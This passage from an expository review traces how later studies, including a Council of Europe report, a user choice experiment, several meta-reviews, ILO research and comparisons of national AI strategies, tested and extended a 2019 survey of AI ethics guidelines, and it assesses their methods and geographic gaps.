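In June 2020 two of the review's authors, Ienca and Vayena, took its findings to the Council of Europe, which drafted the European Convention on Human Rights. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), written for the Council's Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, surveyed soft law and discussed how governments might turn ethical principles into binding rules.

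They gathered 116 documents issued up to February 2020. They screened the 2019 review's own list, three other collections and the websites of 45 leading AI companies, and accepted documents in Spanish and Dutch as well as the 2019 review's five languages. They left out intergovernmental and supranational organisations, which had issued eight of the 2019 review's 84 documents. They sorted the material under the 2019 review's eleven principles. Everything fitted, but since they started with those categories, this is weak evidence that the categories were the right ones.

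All five common principles still appeared in more than half of the documents. Privacy rose from 56% to 64%, perhaps partly because Ienca and Vayena added "confidentiality" to its labels, and responsibility fell from 71% to 68%. Beneficence appeared in 58 of the 116 documents, one short of a majority.

Ienca and Vayena's main addition was a count of the documents that explicitly called for promoting human rights or warned against violating them. They found 62. The share was 58% among documents from the Council of Europe's member countries and 50% among the rest. The larger corpus also included documents from China, Russia and Mexico, but still none from an individual African or South American country.

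Ienca and Vayena advised the committee that soft law should not replace binding rules, and that companies might promote self-regulation to avoid them. They also proposed that governments treat the five common principles as "five priority areas of oversight", a bolder use of the counts than the 2019 review had made. They argued, plausibly, that wide acceptance would make compliance more likely, but a principle that many issuers accept isn't necessarily the one that most needs a law. They partly addressed this problem by asking governments to reconsider sustainability, dignity and solidarity, so that legislation would not repeat the gaps in the guidelines.

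It is unclear how far later Council of Europe texts drew on this advice. Unlike academic citations, the report shows that the findings reached a policy committee, but it does not show that they changed a policy.

### Advice for developers and a survey of users

Other researchers used the eleven principles as a framework. In *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* (2021), Ryan and Stahl combined 82 of the review's documents with nine others and extracted the advice that applied to organisations building or using AI. They grouped it by principle and then by label, with eight labels under transparency. Under explainability, they advise organisations to document how their systems make certain decisions and to be able to reproduce those decisions for an audit. Under interpretability, they suggest that healthcare, criminal justice and welfare bodies reconsider using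 systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

Ryan and Stahl's compilation of recommendations is much closer to usable guidance than a list of principles. But they did not check whether the recommendations were consistent or ethically justified, and they stressed that writing "AI organisations should" did not mean they endorsed each one. A developer who followed all of it would still have to settle the conflicts between guidelines that Jobin and colleagues had found.

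Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, asked which of the eleven principles matter to the people who use AI. They ran a discrete choice experiment, in which participants repeatedly choose between two options and researchers infer how much they value each feature. The 829 participants lived in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each imagined one of three situations: medical diagnosis and treatment, a bank's assessment of a loan application, or teaching by AI. They then made eleven choices between two AI systems, each presented with short descriptions of four principles picked at random from the eleven.

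Privacy came first, followed by justice and fairness, transparency, trust, non-maleficence and responsibility. The participants' top six therefore included all five of the review's common principles. Sustainability and solidarity came last, and had also been near the bottom of the 2019 counts. The preferences were mild. The researchers estimated that about 56% of people would choose a system that offers privacy over an otherwise identical one that offers solidarity.

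Preferences varied by situation and by country. Participants gave non-maleficence more weight in medicine, and put justice and fairness first for loans. Australian participants gave privacy and non-maleficence more weight than average. Chinese participants gave them much less, and put justice and transparency first.

Nine of the eleven principles scored below the overall average in China, which is hard to interpret. Chinese participants may have cared less about most of the principles, or their choices may only have been less consistent, which also pulls the estimates towards zero. Carroll and colleagues found differences between countries, but their test doesn't separate these two explanations. They also recruited the Chinese participants through a different online platform. The order of the principles within China is better evidence of a real difference than the size of the scores.

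Carroll and colleagues also divided the participants into four groups by their pattern of choices. The largest group, 47% of them, showed no clear preference except a slight one for responsibility. The researchers called this group "ethically disengaged" and suggested that its members might trust institutions to supervise AI for them. That is possible, but people who clicked through the choices without much thought would produce a similar pattern. Because the list of options came from the 2019 review, participants could not favour anything outside it, such as human control over AI.

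### Did later reviews find the same principles?

Four later reviews are a better test of the 2019 counts because they used their own selections of documents and mostly their own categories. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 prominent guidelines. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) sorted 36 documents into eight themes. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) coded 200 documents and arrived at 17 principles. *Governing AI in the World of Work* (Daniel Samaan and co-authors) used language models to analyse 245 documents.

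| Review | Documents | Method | The five principles | Geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagendorff | 22 | Marked 22 issues, ignoring most passing mentions | All in more than half, counting safety as non-maleficence | Chosen for prominence, in English only |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Eight themes, each containing narrower principles | All in more than 80%, counting safety as non-maleficence | Several regions, including Latin America and the Middle East |
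| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Team read by hand; one member then checked everything | Broadly confirmed, with safety and harm in separate groups | 41% from the United States and United Kingdom |
| *Governing AI in the World of Work* | 245 | Language models sorted topics into seven clusters | Some principles more prominent; summary gives no ranking | Summary gives no breakdown |

Hagendorff used a stricter rule than the 2019 review, counting an issue only if a document discussed it in at least a paragraph, unless the document was very short. Even so, privacy and fairness each appeared in 18 of the 22 guidelines, accountability in 17, and transparency and safety in 16 each. This partly addresses the concern that passing remarks had inflated the 2019 counts.

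He also suggested that accountability, privacy and fairness are so common because they are relatively easy to express mathematically, so engineers can offer technical solutions for them. He thought care, welfare and social responsibility were harder to treat this way. His own table gives this idea mixed support. The common good, sustainability and well-being, which he counted as one issue, also appeared in 16 guidelines, though they are not easy to express mathematically. Explainability, which has its own field of technical research, appeared in only ten.

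According to Corrêa and colleagues, Fjeld and colleagues found fairness in all 36 of their documents, privacy and accountability in 97%, transparency in 94%, and safety and security in 81%. The other three themes also appeared in most of the documents, with professional responsibility in 78%, and human control of technology and the promotion of human values in 69% each. The review's five principles were therefore common in this sample, but the results don't show that they form a distinct set.

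In Corrêa and colleagues' 2023 review, the five most common groups of principles were much the same as in 2019. The group covering reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness appeared in 78% of documents. Non-maleficence is the hardest of the five to compare, because the 2023 review counted safety in that group and put the general duties to do good and avoid harm in a separate one. The separate group appeared in only 34% of the American documents but in 74% of the Asian ones, where it was among the top five. The low American figure is consistent with safety and security accounting for much of non-maleficence's high count in 2019.

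Different kinds of issuer also favoured different principles, as in the smaller sample that Rudschies and colleagues coded. Transparency was the most common principle in government documents, reliability in company documents, and fairness in civil society documents.

The later reviews also confirmed that guidelines could use the same words and still disagree. Corrêa and colleagues give two examples under privacy, drawn from Fjeld and colleagues' work. A Chinese white paper on standards described AI as able to gather more information about people than they had agreed to share, while an Indian discussion paper aimed to make people aware enough to give effective consent.

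### The geographic skew and the overlapping lists

The United States and the United Kingdom together issued 40% of the documents in the 2019 review and 41% of those in both Ienca and Vayena's report and the 2023 review by Corrêa and colleagues. The 2023 review covered more than twice as many documents as the 2019 one, but only one came from Africa and seven from Latin America, three of them from Brazil.

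The 2019 review left open whether its language rule had caused it to miss documents in Spanish and Portuguese. Corrêa's team, most of whom worked in Brazil, accepted documents in both languages, but only 3.5% of their corpus came from Latin America. Language alone therefore probably doesn't explain the shortage of documents from the region. The team's search may explain some of it, since their published search phrases were in English and one of their two main sources listed no Latin American documents. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022) noted the point about the source in their preprint.

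Corrêa and colleagues also argued that searching for "guidelines" misses ethical rules that take another form. They cited research showing that 17 of the African Union's 55 member states had data protection and privacy laws. A country with a privacy law but no AI principles would not be counted in any of these reviews.

The reviews do not independently confirm one another, because they drew on many of the same documents. Hagendorff's 22 documents include three annual reports by the AI Now Institute, the OpenAI charter and the principles of DeepMind's ethics unit, all of which Jobin and colleagues had also coded. Ienca and Vayena screened both the 2019 list and Fjeld's. Corrêa and colleagues took most of their documents from AlgorithmWatch's inventory and the collection that Zeng and colleagues began. They also discuss texts by Sage, Telefónica and the Internet Society that are among the 84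 documents in the 2019 review.

Several teams read overlapping documents with different categories and got similar results, so those results probably don't depend on how one team coded the documents. This is reassuring because the 2019 review reported no measure of agreement between its coders. The similar results are much weaker evidence about documents that none of the teams found. Corrêa and colleagues complained that earlier reviewers had not released their data in a form that would let others repeat the work, and they published their own dataset and code.

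The reviews also cover much the same period. The 2023 review included more than twice as many documents as the 2019 one, but 129 of its 200 came out between 2017 and 2019. Newer guidelines may be harder to collect. AlgorithmWatch stopped accepting submissions to its inventory in April 2024, after failing to get enough help from volunteers, and keeps it online only as an archive.

### Work, solidarity and the International Labour Organization

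Samaan and co-authors focused more narrowly on how their 245 guidelines addressed work. They used language models to sort the texts by topic, and work was not one of the seven resulting clusters. They then had Google's Gemini check whether each guideline discussed ethical principles in connection with work, and most did.

In October 2026, Samaan and Jordi Agustí-Panareda of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, drew on this review in a working paper. According to Human Resources Director's *AI ethics guidelines overlook labour standards, ILO paper finds* (2026), over 60% of the 245 guidelines discuss AI and work, but under a fifth refer to the ILO or any of its standards.

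In the 2019 review, solidarity appeared in six of 84 documents, or 7%, and Jobin and colleagues linked it mainly to the effects of AI on jobs. The review also recorded concerns about employment under justice and sustainability, so a guideline could discuss job losses at length without being counted under solidarity. The difference between that 7% and the later figure of over 60% therefore doesn't show that attention to workers rose by that much. Other reviewers' figures vary just as widely with their categories. Hagendorff found the future of employment and workers' rights in nine of the 22 guidelines he reviewed, and solidarity in eleven, but he grouped solidarity with inclusion, which the 2019 review put under justice.

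The two findings are compatible and suggest that many issuers worry about AI's effects on workers, but few treat solidarity as a principle or refer to existing labour standards. Agustí-Panareda and Samaan found no clear equivalent to collective bargaining in AI ethics. They argue that most of the principles protect individuals, while labour standards give more weight to workers acting together. A guideline could promise each employee transparency and fair treatment without giving a union any say in whether the employer adopts an AI system.

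Both authors work for the ILO, whose standards they want guideline issuers to use. A guideline can protect workers without naming the ILO, so Samaan and co-authors also looked for indirect references to the ILO's fundamental principles. They found only slightly more of these than direct mentions.

### National and regional strategies

By the end of 2025, 95 countries had published national AI strategies. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, August 2026) compared 74 of these and three regional strategies, from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. Faveri and Bhasin searched country by country, which finds documents from poorer regions better than searching for phrases and following links. Their examples include Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and Zambia. But they excluded 11 strategies that were not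 in English, and a government's plan for AI is a different kind of document from a set of ethical principles.

Faveri and Bhasin read each strategy for its goals, methods and principles, developed a list of codes from their reading, and recorded which codes were present in each strategy. They used "convergence" to mean that countries' policies were alike or becoming more alike over time, whereas Jobin and colleagues had used it to mean that a principle appeared in most documents.

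Ethical use of AI appears as a principle in 68 of the 74 strategies, often with references to privacy, transparency and trust. Support for national AI research is even more common, at 71. Human rights appear as a goal in only 23, and human dignity and diversity each appear in fewer than 35. Governments agree that AI should be ethical, much as the issuers of guidelines did, but they commit less often to anything specific.

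The evidence for change over time is weaker. Faveri and Bhasin added up the codes for each year without adjusting for the number of strategies, which ranged from three in 2017 to 18 in 2019. They explain that percentages would also mislead with so few documents a year. That is fair, but it means their claim that convergence sped up after 2020 has little support.

Faveri and Bhasin also compared national strategies with the regional strategy that covers each country. EU members agreed closely with the European Commission on economic goals and regulation. Many gave less attention to diversity and inclusion than the Commission did, but member states mentioned human rights and national security more often. Faveri and Bhasin attribute the agreement partly to the EU's authority over its members. However, they date the EU's regional strategy to 2025, and their examples, the Irish and Italian strategies,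 are from 2024. Ireland and Italy therefore can't have been following the 2025 strategy, though they may have followed earlier EU plans or laws.

Of the three regions, the African Union had the closest agreement between regional and national strategies. Its members largely shared its aims on growth, education, research, ethical use and data protection, and only two national goals were missing from the continental strategy. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little expertise of their own may have used the regional strategy as a template. Their comparison can't establish this, because countries with similar needs could arrive at similar plans independently. Kenya's 2025 strategy aims to make the country Africa's leading AI hub. Faveri and Bhasin count this as agreement with the African Union's priorities, but Kenya could easily have chosen that goal without the regional strategy.
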